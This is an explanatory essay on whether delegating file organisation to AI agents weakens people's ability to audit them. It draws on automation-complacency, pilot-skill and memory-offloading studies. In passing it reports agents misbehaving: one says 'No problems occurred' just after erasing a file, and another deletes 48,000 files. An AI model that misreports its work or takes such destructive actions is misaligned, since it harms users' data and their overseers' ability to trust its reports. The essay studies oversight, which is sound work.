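# Does handing file and workflow management to AI agents make people worse at checking them?

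## What it takes to check an agent's filing

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as commands that move, rename and delete files. Programmers are the largest group of users, but agents now work on ordinary documents too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells an agent for office work called Claude Cowork. In *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the company includes sorting a Downloads folder by type and date among its sample tasks, and invites users to describe the result they want, leave, and come back to finished work.

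Delegating a task to an agent means giving it authority to do the task and to decide how. The person who delegates is still responsible for what the agent does. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users that they are responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including any data it opens or changes. So somebody still has to audit the work by checking, while it runs or afterwards, whether the agent did what the person wanted and nothing else.

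People who sort their own files learn what they have and where it is. They use that knowledge when they check the filing, and they may stop acquiring it once an agent does the sorting. But an agent that makes few mistakes needs less checking, so people could become worse at checking and still end up with better-kept files. Which effect matters more depends on what kinds of mistakes agents make and what it takes to notice them.

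### From instruction to summary

Suppose a freelance translator keeps 2,000 files in one folder: contracts, invoices, scans, tax papers, glossaries, old drafts. She tells an agent to sort them by subject and year, give them sensible names and remove duplicates. The agent lists the folder, opens some files and proposes a plan with eleven subfolders and a naming pattern. She approves the plan.

An agent works in a loop. The language model never accesses the disk directly, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents misuse file access. The model outputs a request to use a tool, and a surrounding program, the harness, runs the request and returns the result. The model then outputs its next request. One session can run to hundreds of rounds.

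The harness sometimes stops to show a permission prompt, a request that the user approve an action before the agent takes it. The settings determine how often this happens. In Cowork's Manual mode, the agent pauses for approval of its actions. In Auto mode, an automated check screens most actions and the agent pauses only for some. In Skip mode, almost no actions are screened or need approval. By default, Cowork also requires approval before it permanently deletes a file, but Anthropic warns that this protection doesn't cover sessions in which Claude operates the computer's screen and mouse.

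Prompts usually show a command but not its effect, which the user needs to know to check an agent's filing. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run a short setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A prompt tied to deletion may also fail to appear when a file is lost in another way. On many systems, for example, using the ordinary move command to put a file where another has the same name replaces the existing file without warning.

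The user can also read the action trace, the record of the agent's steps. Few people will read hundreds of steps, and Anthropic says users "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command". It advises them to watch for unexpected patterns, such as the agent opening files they never mentioned. This is sensible, but users need to know what to expect before they can follow it.

The agent's summary of its own work comes last, and it can be wrong. In one incident that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

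A real session looks much like the invented one. In *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files in my Downloads*, a blogger describes how the agent took inventory, proposed eleven main folders, waited for approval and then moved hundreds of files at a time, mostly by file type. It later renamed 17 documents and 50 images. The blogger judged the suggested names about 70% accurate, so if that rate holds for the 67 files, about 20 now have names that are inaccurate in some way. The agent started with 2,200 files and finished with 2,101 sorted, and the blogger doesn't explain the difference. Deleted installers or loose rounding may account for it, but an audit would need to establish the cause.

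### Seven errors in 2,000 files

Back to the translator. Her agent reports that it has sorted everything and removed 39 duplicates. In fact it has made seven errors.

A file count would catch some filing errors. So would a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes when the contents change. The user could make a manifest, a list of every file with its size and checksum, before and after the work and compare the two. She asked only for sorting, renaming and the removal of duplicates, so every remaining file should have the same checksum as before.

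| What went wrong | What a count or checksum shows | What the owner has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A scanned guarantee vanished when another file with the same name landed on top of it | 1,960 files remain where there should be 1,961 | Nothing, to see that a file is gone |
| A spreadsheet of invoices lost its second half | A smaller size and a new checksum | Nothing, to see that the file changed |
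| The agent removed one of two contracts with the same client as a duplicate | The removed file had no exact twin | That there were two contracts, with different rates |
| An old price list sits in the current folder and the new one under "Old versions" | Nothing | Which list she sends to clients |
| A tax form for her late father's estate sits among her own returns | Nothing | Whose form it is |
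| An unsigned draft now has the name "Lease 2025" | Nothing | That she signed a different text |
| A glossary moved to "Reference" | One changed location among hundreds | That her translation program opens it from the old place |

Anyone who runs the comparison will find the missing guarantee and the cut-off spreadsheet without relying on memory. A program can also run the comparison.

The contract falls in between. Suppose 30 of the 39 removed files were exact copies and the other nine were near-copies, eight of them the same text saved twice. The checksums single out all nine, because saving a document again often changes its bytes, but they don't show which one she will need. She could feasibly open and compare nine files, but she has to realise that a different rate in a nearly identical contract is the point of the document and not a typing error.

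The last four errors are silent, meaning they set off no warning and leave a plausible result. The contract error is also silent for anyone who makes no manifest. A careful stranger might catch one or two by reading the files, since the father's first name is on the form. But a stranger can only tell what a file contains, not what the owner uses it for, and would see nothing wrong with the glossary in "Reference".

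In tests, agents have kept every file and still put some in the wrong place. In *InfoOrgBench*, Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents 150 tasks, each of which involved sorting 36 to 60 short text records into two levels of folders. The records came from public sources whose original hierarchy the researchers knew. The agents could run an inventory check that reported missing, duplicated, changed or unplaced files but did not assess whether files were in the right folders. One set of tasks used excerpts from software design proposals, to be grouped by proposal and then by the team that owned each one. Of 1,250 results in that set, 596 kept every proposal intact but made at least one mistake in the grouping by team. In a different set, three results put every record into a single folder, which passed the inventory check but scored zero for structure.

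The design excerpts never name the owning team, so the agents had to infer it, much as the translator had to with the tax form. The comparison is limited because Ou and colleagues scored agreement with the source's own hierarchy, and another arrangement might have served a reader just as well. The records also didn't belong to a person who would have to find them again.

### What the owner knows without looking

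The last four rows of the table require a mental model of one's own data, meaning what a person knows without looking about which files exist, where they are, which version counts and why. Files record the reasons least reliably. For example, the date of last change on a price list shows when somebody saved it, but not that she opened the old list in March only to copy a paragraph from it.

A better agent could work out some of this from the files. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated office workspaces with more than 20,000 files in all, and found that tracing which file derives from which was one of their main weaknesses. Its scoring was designed around the concern that an agent can write a plausible summary from an obsolete version. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used over 2,000 real files, condensed into three personal profiles,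 and asked agents to infer the owners' preferences, routines and ways of working. The best system answered 48.3% of those questions correctly. That was in April 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so the figure will soon be out of date. Better models will probably reduce the difficulty without removing it, because some of the relevant facts are intentions that nobody wrote down. An agent can ask about those, but only if it has some reason to suspect that it should.

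An owner may not know what is in a folder before the agent arrives. The blogger with the crowded Downloads folder had no idea how much it held until the agent's inventory listed 805 PNG images and 290 PDFs. The folder also held 2 gigabytes of outdated installers. Delegation can therefore add to a person's knowledge of their files as well as erode it. But a list of files is the easy part to supply, and the translator's trouble is with versions and purposes.

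### Three different losses

"Worse at checking" can mean three things, and the translator could suffer any of them without the others.

After a dozen reorganisations without errors, a user may read the agent's summary, see no problems reported, and stop checking the files. She still knows her files as well as ever but doesn't use that knowledge. Researchers call it complacency when a person checks an automated system less than its reliability warrants. But checking less may be reasonable, for example when someone checks half as often because the agent errs a quarter as often.

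She might instead check the folder but no longer know what should be in it. She opens the lease folder, finds one file with a sensible name and moves on because she has forgotten that a signed version existed. The cause may be cognitive offloading, the use of an external aid, such as a file or a device, to reduce mental work. Telling her to be more careful wouldn't help much, because she was already careful.

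Finally, she may lose the skill of checking. She may still know that there were two contracts but have forgotten how to compare two documents, sort a folder by size, read a file command or get yesterday's copy out of a backup. Unlike knowledge of her own data, these skills carry over from one folder to another. Automation researchers often group the loss of awareness and the loss of skill together as the out-of-the-loop problem, which affects people who watch a process instead of running it.

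General accounts of human oversight make similar distinctions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as signal detection. The relevant cue has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control and the right motivation. The translator who stops looking has the knowledge but lacks the motivation, while the one who has forgotten the signed lease has the motivation but lacks the knowledge. Both accounts were written with trained or designated overseers in mind. They don't cover household folders, and people checking their own files at home are rarely overseers of that kind.

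### How many errors get through

The simplest useful measure is the detection rate, the share of existing errors that a person finds. It breaks into two factors:

detection rate = chance of looking × chance of recognising

The second factor is the chance that someone who looks at the affected file will recognise the error. Complacency lowers the first factor, while a faded mental model or a lost skill mainly lowers the second.

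Suppose an early agent makes 20 errors in the translator's folder. She distrusts it, so she has a 90% chance of opening any affected file, and she recognises 90% of the errors she sees. Her detection rate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so she finds about 16 errors and misses about 4. Some years later, a better agent makes 5 errors. She now opens half the affected files and recognises 80% of the errors she sees. Her detection rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, so she finds 2 errors and misses 3.

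She has become much worse at checking by any ordinary standard, yet fewer errors remain in her folder. A study could correctly report a decline or an improvement, depending on whether it measured only her detection rate or only the state of her folder.

The margin is small. If she catches 40% of the errors, she is better off as long as the agent makes six or fewer. With the seven in the table, she would miss 4.2 on average, slightly more than in the clumsy agent's day.

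These figures also treat all errors alike, but some are easier to catch than others. A manifest would reveal the missing guarantee and the cut-off spreadsheet however much she had forgotten. If she catches 40% of the other five errors, she misses three. If agents learn to stop losing files before they learn which version counts, the remaining errors will be harder to recognise on average than today's, and the second factor will fall even for someone who remembers everything. The *InfoOrgBench* results are consistent with agents improving in that order. The first factor also tends to fall as agents improve. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) identifies highly reliable systems as the setting where people find failures especially hard to detect.

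### Rare and severe errors

Counting missed errors makes sense only if they all do about the same harm. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and accounting for severity can reverse the result above.

Suppose the translator loses ten minutes to each ordinary error she misses. She then loses 38 minutes per reorganisation to the clumsy agent's 3.8 missed errors and 30 minutes to the better agent's 3. Suppose also that in one reorganisation out of 200, either agent makes an error that loses her 100 hours unless she catches it in time to undo it. If she never caught these errors, she would lose an average of 30 more minutes per reorganisation. Her detection rate of 81% with the clumsy agent reduces that to 5.7 minutes, while her rate of 40% with the better agent reduces it to 18. She is therefore slightly worse off with the better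 agent, losing 48 minutes per reorganisation in total rather than about 44, although it makes a quarter as many ordinary errors.

This conclusion assumes that severe errors stay as frequent while ordinary errors decline. If severe errors also fell to a quarter of their current rate, from one in 200 runs to one in 800, her total under the better agent would be about 35 minutes and she would be right to relax. Whether severe errors become rarer in step with trivial ones is an empirical question. A person can't answer it from experience with one folder, because an error that happens once in 200 runs probably wouldn't appear in 50 runs anyway.

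Some severe errors are also easier to notice than others. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported a case in which an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. An owner hardly needs a detailed mental model to notice such a loss, and a backup is more helpful. The mental model is most useful for severe errors that are easy to miss, such as the missing contract, which the translator may discover only when the client disputes her rate and the backup that held it has expired.

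### What a direct test would have to measure

Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks people's knowledge of their own files from before delegation to after it. The closest model for such a study comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete coding tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered a planted defect that passed the available checks. They separately measured how thorough participants thought they had been, what they did to check, and whether they fixed the defect. The defect remained in 43 tasks, and participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of them. A survey asking people whether they check their agents properly would have missed this problem.

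Those participants had a written brief to check the code against. The owner of a personal folder has only memory to check it against, so a test of filing would have to measure that memory directly. Researchers could first quiz participants on whether particular documents exist in their real files, where they are, and which version is valid. They would then randomly assign participants to either delegate their filing to an agent or keep filing by hand for several months, then repeat the quiz. The hand-filing group is essential because people forget files they never open, with or without an agent.

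In the audit, the researchers would plant a known number of errors of each kind in a copy of the folder and log which files each participant opened. They could then measure separately how often participants looked at an affected file and how often they recognised the error when they did. They would also have to count false alarms, because a participant who flags every file finds every error. To test recognition alone, they could take some participants straight to the affected folders. To test skill without the advantage of knowing one's own data, they could give participants a stranger's folder and a written description of how it should look. To tell whether people ended up worse off, they would need to know how many errors the agent actually made and estimate how much harm each one does, because a lower detection rate alone can't show that.

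The hardest part of a realistic test may be keeping the errors rare. Seven errors in 2,000 files is about one in 286, and a participant who finds a planted mistake every few minutes will soon start checking again. The test therefore needs either many participants or a long time to run.

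## Laboratory research on people who supervise automation

Psychologists have spent decades studying people who supervise machines, mostly in aircraft and industrial plants. The experiments below show what can happen when a person stops doing a job and starts watching a machine do it, though none involves personal files. Some examine whether people still monitor the machine, and others examine what they know or can still do.

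### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the standard account of the problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process control, which means keeping the temperatures, pressures and flows in a plant at the right levels. She argued that designers who consider human operators unreliable automate as much of their work as they can. The operators still have to do whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it fails.

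Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. An operator who has only been watching may have become a beginner again, and then has trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy corrections. Because something has usually gone wrong by the time he takes over, he needs more skill than normal operation requires.

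A supervisor who has to take over from automation also needs two kinds of knowledge. The first is long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people acquire by acting and seeing the results, and recall less easily the less they use it. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have the same skills. The second is a running picture of what the process is doing now, which consists less of raw readings than of conclusions, such as what is about to happen and what the operator will do about it. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. A supervisor who suddenly has to step in acts without it.

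Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a source for only about half an hour when little was happening. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The computer also makes decisions faster than a person can follow and takes more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the plant uses a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should use.

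This argument draws on earlier studies and plant experience, with hardly any figures. Supervisors can also lose either their attention or their skill to intervene without losing the other. Later experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem mostly tested one part of the argument at a time.

### Looking less

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes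 for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. This compares steady with changing reliability, which is different from comparing good with bad automation. One plausible explanation is that people settle on a level of attention, while a routine that repeatedly gets worse and then improves gives them a reason to keep checking.

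The researchers also tried the monitoring task alone, without the tracking and fuel tasks. People then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was steady, so they could evidently recognise a failure when they attended to it. When they also had the other tasks, any drop in detection probably came from looking less often, since their knowledge and skill seem to have been intact.

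According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects both naive and expert participants, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review similarly concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people using an imperfect decision aid miss what it fails to report or follow its wrong advice.

### Losing track

Somebody who looks at the right moment still needs what researchers call situation awareness, an understanding of the current state of a process and where it is heading. Researchers often measure it by freezing a simulation, blanking the displays and asking participants what was on them.

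Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied situation awareness in a navigation task that they automated with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions. They varied how much control people kept over those decisions, and then the expert system failed. People with low situation awareness made slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. The researchers thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people who are given a decision can read it without working through the information behind it.

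The file translator from the previous section did something similar when she approved a plan with eleven subfolders. If she had drawn it up herself, she would have had to decide where the glossary belongs, and might have remembered that another program opens it. The experiment only partly supports this analogy. Endsley and Kiris studied knowledge of a changing situation over a short period, whereas an owner's mental model of her data builds up over years. The harm they found was also a delay of a few seconds, which can matter a great deal to a pilot but makes no difference to the translator, so the important result for her is the lower awareness.

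### Sixteen airline pilots without their computers

The best evidence on skill comes from people who had used automation for most of their careers. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots had an average of 17,844 flight hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along its route. Each pilot flew with a copilot who carried out routine requests but had been told not to help with problems.

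The pilots' hand and eye skills held up well, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the flying aids turned off. When they flew an arrival that way, they left the assigned course in one of 48 cases, strayed from their assigned speed in seven and strayed from their altitude in five. On autopilot, they strayed from their speed in four cases and their altitude in one, but these differences weren't statistically significant. In one phase, the climb after an abandoned landing, pilots did worse with a mixture of manual and automatic control than when flying entirely by hand. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand while the automation computed the steering and set the thrust, compared with two when they had no such help.

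Navigation went much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate with older radio equipment, which none of them still practised with. All but one could tune the equipment and all but one could fly to the first radio station, so they hadn't forgotten how to work it. The trouble came later:

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
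|---|---|
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Four pilots read a required descent on their chart, said it aloud and then didn't descend. Only one pilot got through the exercise without any of these errors. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science, "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it." This is close to Bainbridge's running picture, except that these pilots had lost some of their ability to build one. The study therefore mainly measures a loss of skill, and it measures a loss of knowledge only as a consequence of that.

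A third part of the study comes closer to auditing. The researchers caused three instrument failures and disabled the usual warnings. The pilots said that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but noticing didn't always prevent errors in altitude or speed. When the altimeter lagged, 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and the other five all went on to deviate from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning that shakes the control column, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline training did no better than the others.

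The study can't establish whether automation caused these problems, because it didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had never used a flight management computer. In an older experiment, which Casner and colleagues took as their starting point, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. Those pilots also kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures, keep track of position and recognise abnormal situations. The similar pattern makes disuse a reasonable explanation, although four months without flying isn't the same as years of supervising a computer.

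Casner and colleagues suspected that whether pilots keep their skills depends on what they do while the computer navigates. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer on, and 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers interpret this to mean that pilots who follow along while the computer works keep their skills and those who don't lose them. If so, file owners could delegate without losing much skill, provided they pay attention. But with 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. Some people may also be more distractible, and would have made more errors even if they had never flown with a computer.

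### What 18 experiments show together

Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to find out whether more automation brings more of these problems. They defined the degree of automation as how many stages of a task the machine handles and how much authority it has at each. The four stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A filing program that handles all four could list the files, flag likely duplicates, choose which copy to delete and delete it.

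The experiments used such different tasks that the researchers compared rankings rather than scores. For each experiment, they ranked the degrees of automation and the results, then computed Kendall's tau, which measures how well the two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if performance improves with every increase in automation, −1 if it worsens with every increase, and about 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

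While the automation worked, the average tau for performance was +0.51, based on 16 experiments. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34, based on nine. For situation awareness it was −0.29, based on 11. Supporters call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because, as Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), put it, "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

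The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared a machine that only gathered or analysed information with one that also chose the action. The average in these experiments was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues attributed this to the awareness that people keep when they choose actions themselves. An agent that decides which files are duplicates and removes them clearly chooses the action, and it is at least doubtful that a person who clicks "approve" on its plan is choosing too.

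But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of those researchers also worked on the meta-analysis. Tau also ignores the size of a difference, so in an experiment with only two conditions, any statistically significant drop gives −1, however small.

Applying these numbers to files raises a further problem. In a breakdown, the automation stops and the person takes over the job. If an agent quit halfway through a folder, its owner would probably notice, but the translator's agent carries on and gets things wrong. The figure for situation awareness is more relevant because it also covers cases in which people failed to react to something the automation hadn't reported, or followed its wrong advice. However, it combines looking and knowing in one number, and the results behind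 it are mixed. Five of the 11 experiments found less awareness with more automation, four found no relationship and two found more awareness. Tau was −0.84 in Endsley and Kiris's experiment and +0.60 in Endsley's later experiment with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

### The dispute over professionals

Students were the participants in all but four of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four separately in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). Three measured situation awareness, and none found any relationship between it and the degree of automation. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relationship either. They accepted that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in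 a few hours, but saw little reason to expect it in complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack effect themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, helped by a computerised system that had one manual version and three degrees of automation. If the lumberjack effect applied, more automation should have made the crews less aware of the situation and worse at handling failures. Instead, their situation awareness rose, and neither their workload nor their handling of failures showed the predicted effect.

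Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, for five reasons. The failure was in a plant valve rather than the computerised system, and a system that helps crews deal with faults might well help them with that one. The original researchers measured awareness by asking which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. There were only eight crews per condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance at failure. Finally, operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, but the original researchers discounted these reports because performance hadn't changed.

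In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and stood by their conclusion. Their study weakens the claim that the trade-off is general, and Wickens and colleagues accept that its role in real work is an open question. But the objection about the valve seems decisive to me when it comes to checking an agent. A test in which the procedure system stays correct while something else fails provides little evidence about whether people notice when the system itself is wrong.

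The objection about awareness carries less weight for files than for power plants. Wickens and colleagues ask whether operators are aware of current values. The equivalent for a file owner is knowing which files exist and where they are, which she needs to know but can look up. She can't look up which price list counts, and knowing that is closer to knowing which readings matter. The crews kept or even gained that kind of knowledge while automation did more of the work, but this may have been due to their training, and the owner of a household folder has no equivalent training.

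### From control rooms to folders

The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to office workers who oversee AI agents. Parts of her argument apply less well to files, mainly because there is more time to check them. A plant operator has to notice a fault as it develops and may have seconds to respond, but the translator can check her folder the next morning. She doesn't need to stare at a screen for half an hour, and it doesn't matter that the agent works faster than she can follow, so two of Bainbridge's reasons for calling monitoring impossible don't apply. Her third reason, that the machine is used because its judgement is better, is only partly true of an agent that doesn't know which price list goes to clients. Bainbridge concluded that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers".

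The translator's knowledge of her files also stays accurate longer. An operator's picture of a process goes out of date within minutes, while a signed lease stays the same for years. But the operator can rebuild his picture from the instruments in half an hour or less. If the translator forgets why she kept two contracts, there may be no record of the reason. I expect people to lose knowledge of their files more slowly than operators lose track of a process, but to find it much harder to recover. Experiments that last a few hours can't test this.

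Having plenty of time only helps people who begin an audit. The pilots noticed nearly every failure partly because a needle moved or the control column shook while they were sitting in the cockpit. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, and warned that they can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A sensible folder name hides a silent filing error in a similar way. The pilots also faced three instrument failures in about five hours of testing, whereas an owner might go for months without seeing a mistake.

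In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants monitored the automation very well when they had nothing else to do, but less well when they were also steering and managing fuel. A person who sets aside an evening to go through a folder resembles the first group, and one who delegates filing to get on with something else resembles the second. The second case is probably more common, since saving time is much of the reason for using an agent.

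Records, too, help only if people pay attention to them. File owners who have action traces, manifests and backups can reconstruct what happened long after the event. But they can also scroll through a trace without taking anything in, as Bainbridge's operators did when they copied down their readings.

Unlike most file owners, pilots and plant operators have to qualify for their work, and they rehearse failures. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' hand-eye skills survived long periods without practice, but they assumed that the pilots had mastered those skills first, and cautioned that the finding might not hold if initial training changed. Most people have never learned to compare two folders or restore a backup well enough for the skill to survive years of disuse. But training didn't prevent the pilots' navigation skills from declining, and experts become complacent too. A lack of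 training probably puts file owners further behind pilots and operators in skill than in attention.

People can be ignorant of their own files without having delegated anything, as the blogger's Downloads folder showed. Bainbridge pointed out that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the readings they use for their own task, but may be as bad as anyone else at noticing changes in other readings. People can't lose knowledge they never had, so any loss from delegating to an agent should mostly affect the files they used to handle themselves.

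The choice of participants matters in this research. Most people who delegate their filing today spent years doing it themselves, like the former manual operators on whose skills Bainbridge thought automated plants depended. They may still audit files well for some time after handing over the work. People who have used an agent since their first job may never have gained the same knowledge, and a before-and-after study of experienced filers would not detect this.

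## Memory experiments with information entrusted to files

The automation experiments provide little evidence about what people remember of information they have stored. Psychologists study this as a form of cognitive offloading, usually by having people save information in a file and then testing what they remember without it. One group of researchers also secretly altered the file, which is the closest laboratory equivalent of an agent's silent error.

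### An extra word in the list

*Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. In the first, 72 students listened to about 20 unrelated words, a few seconds apart, and typed each one into a text file. Their screen then went dark while they counted backwards aloud in sevens for 30 seconds. When it came back on, they wrote down the words they had heard, with the file to help them, and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100%.

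The first three rounds went normally, which gave the students reason to trust the file. In the fourth round, while they were counting, a researcher inserted an extra word at the top or in the middle of their list.

All 72 students copied the extra word onto their paper, but 19 gave it a confidence of 0%, perhaps because they thought their job was to copy out the file. The later questions are therefore more informative. The researchers first asked whether anything had stood out in the final list. Then they said they might have added a word and asked the students to pick it out. A guess would be right about 5% of the time.

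The second experiment, with 40 people, added a memory test without the file. The third, with 120 people, dropped the copying. Participants saw the words one at a time and, with their file available, rated how likely each was to have been on the original list. In the table, 50% confidence is the dividing line for the first two experiments.

| Experiment and position of the extra word | Judged it genuine | Showed some awareness when asked about the final list | Picked it out when told of a possible addition |
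|---|---|---|---|
| First, top | 47% | 44% | 53% |
| First, middle | 86% | 14% | 28% |
| Second, middle | 53% | 20% | 28% |
| Third, top | 77% | 5% | 27% |
| Third, middle | 78% | 5% | 18% |

When asked about the list, at most a fifth of people showed any awareness of the change, except among the students in the first experiment whose extra word came at the top. Most people couldn't find the extra word even after a strong hint. The results vary a lot between experiments, partly because each person could be fooled only once.

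People can normally tell a new word from an old one. In a later test without the file, participants in the third experiment wrongly accepted only 4% of completely new words, compared with 78% for the new word in their file. The comparison isn't exact, because every earlier word they had judged with the file available was genuine, so some may have been answering "yes" out of habit. Participants who accepted an extra word in the middle of the list also seemed to hesitate, taking about 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 for a genuine word in that position.

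Risko and colleagues suggest two reasons why people accept such words. They remember saved information poorly, so they have little to compare the file with. They also expect to remember it poorly, so an unfamiliar word doesn't alarm them. The translator could likewise assume that an unfamiliar document was one she had forgotten.

In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, people probably missed failures because they looked less often. In these experiments, everyone copied or rated the altered item, so the main problem was failing to recognize the change.

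### Remembering what the file said

The second experiment included a surprise memory test. After another 30 seconds of counting, participants had to say, without their files, which words they had heard in the final list. They said they had heard the inserted word 60% of the time, genuine words 66% of the time and new words 2.5% of the time. With only 40 people, the true figure for the inserted word could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 73%. In the larger third experiment, the figures were 48% for the inserted word and 70% for genuine words. Participants also said yes to 35% of the words from the previous list, so they often confused one list with another.

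Some of this is probably confusion about where the word came from. Participants had seen the inserted word a minute or two earlier, so they correctly found it familiar but misremembered having heard it. But an owner checking her files could make the same mistake. If the translator opens the unsigned draft called "Lease 2025" and sees nothing wrong, she may later remember it as the text she signed. A check that misses an error could therefore damage the knowledge she needs for the next check. For the same reason, a study of delegation should quiz owners about their files before showing them what the agent did.

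### Doubting the file

If people accept an altered file because they trust it, learning of earlier tampering should make them more careful. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*. In their first experiment, 94% of 32 students accepted an inserted word as genuine. After the researchers revealed the tampering and repeated it with a new list, acceptance fell to 72%.

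The second experiment had 160 online participants, who had to type only the words they thought were genuine. Among those who learned of the first insertion, the share who typed the inserted word fell from 78% to 41%. Among those who didn't, it fell only from 65% to 58%. The notice had little effect on a genuine word used for comparison, which 93% typed before the notice and 90% after. The notice therefore seems to have made people more discerning, not just more suspicious of everything.

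A third experiment, again with 160 people, varied what people expected rather than the file's reliability. After three normal rounds, half learned that they wouldn't have their file for the next test. They got it anyway, with an extra word in it, and 44% accepted the word, compared with 66% of those who had expected the file. The first group had probably memorised the list more carefully, although Pereira and colleagues note that the file's unexpected return may itself have made them suspicious.

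Recognising an error thus depends on how well a person remembers the original and how much evidence she needs before she doubts the file. An owner who has become complacent because she trusts her agent may check fewer files and also need more evidence before she doubts the ones she checks. The experiments can't fully separate memory from doubt, because people who knew about the tampering may also have memorised the next list better.

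In the second experiment, people who caught the first inserted word had also been less likely to accept genuine words in the earlier rounds, accepting 80% of them compared with 93% for everyone else. A file owner who was equally strict would find more of the agent's errors but also question more files that were fine.

### Details fade before themes

In *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, Kelly and Risko (2022) tested whether people remember saved information less well because they put less effort into learning it. In two experiments, with 90 and 110 people, participants typed words into a file, taking as long as they liked over each one. Nobody could use the file in the final test, but only half knew that in advance. Those who expected to have it recalled 24% of the words in one experiment and 26% in the other, compared with 47% and 43% for those who knew they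 wouldn't.

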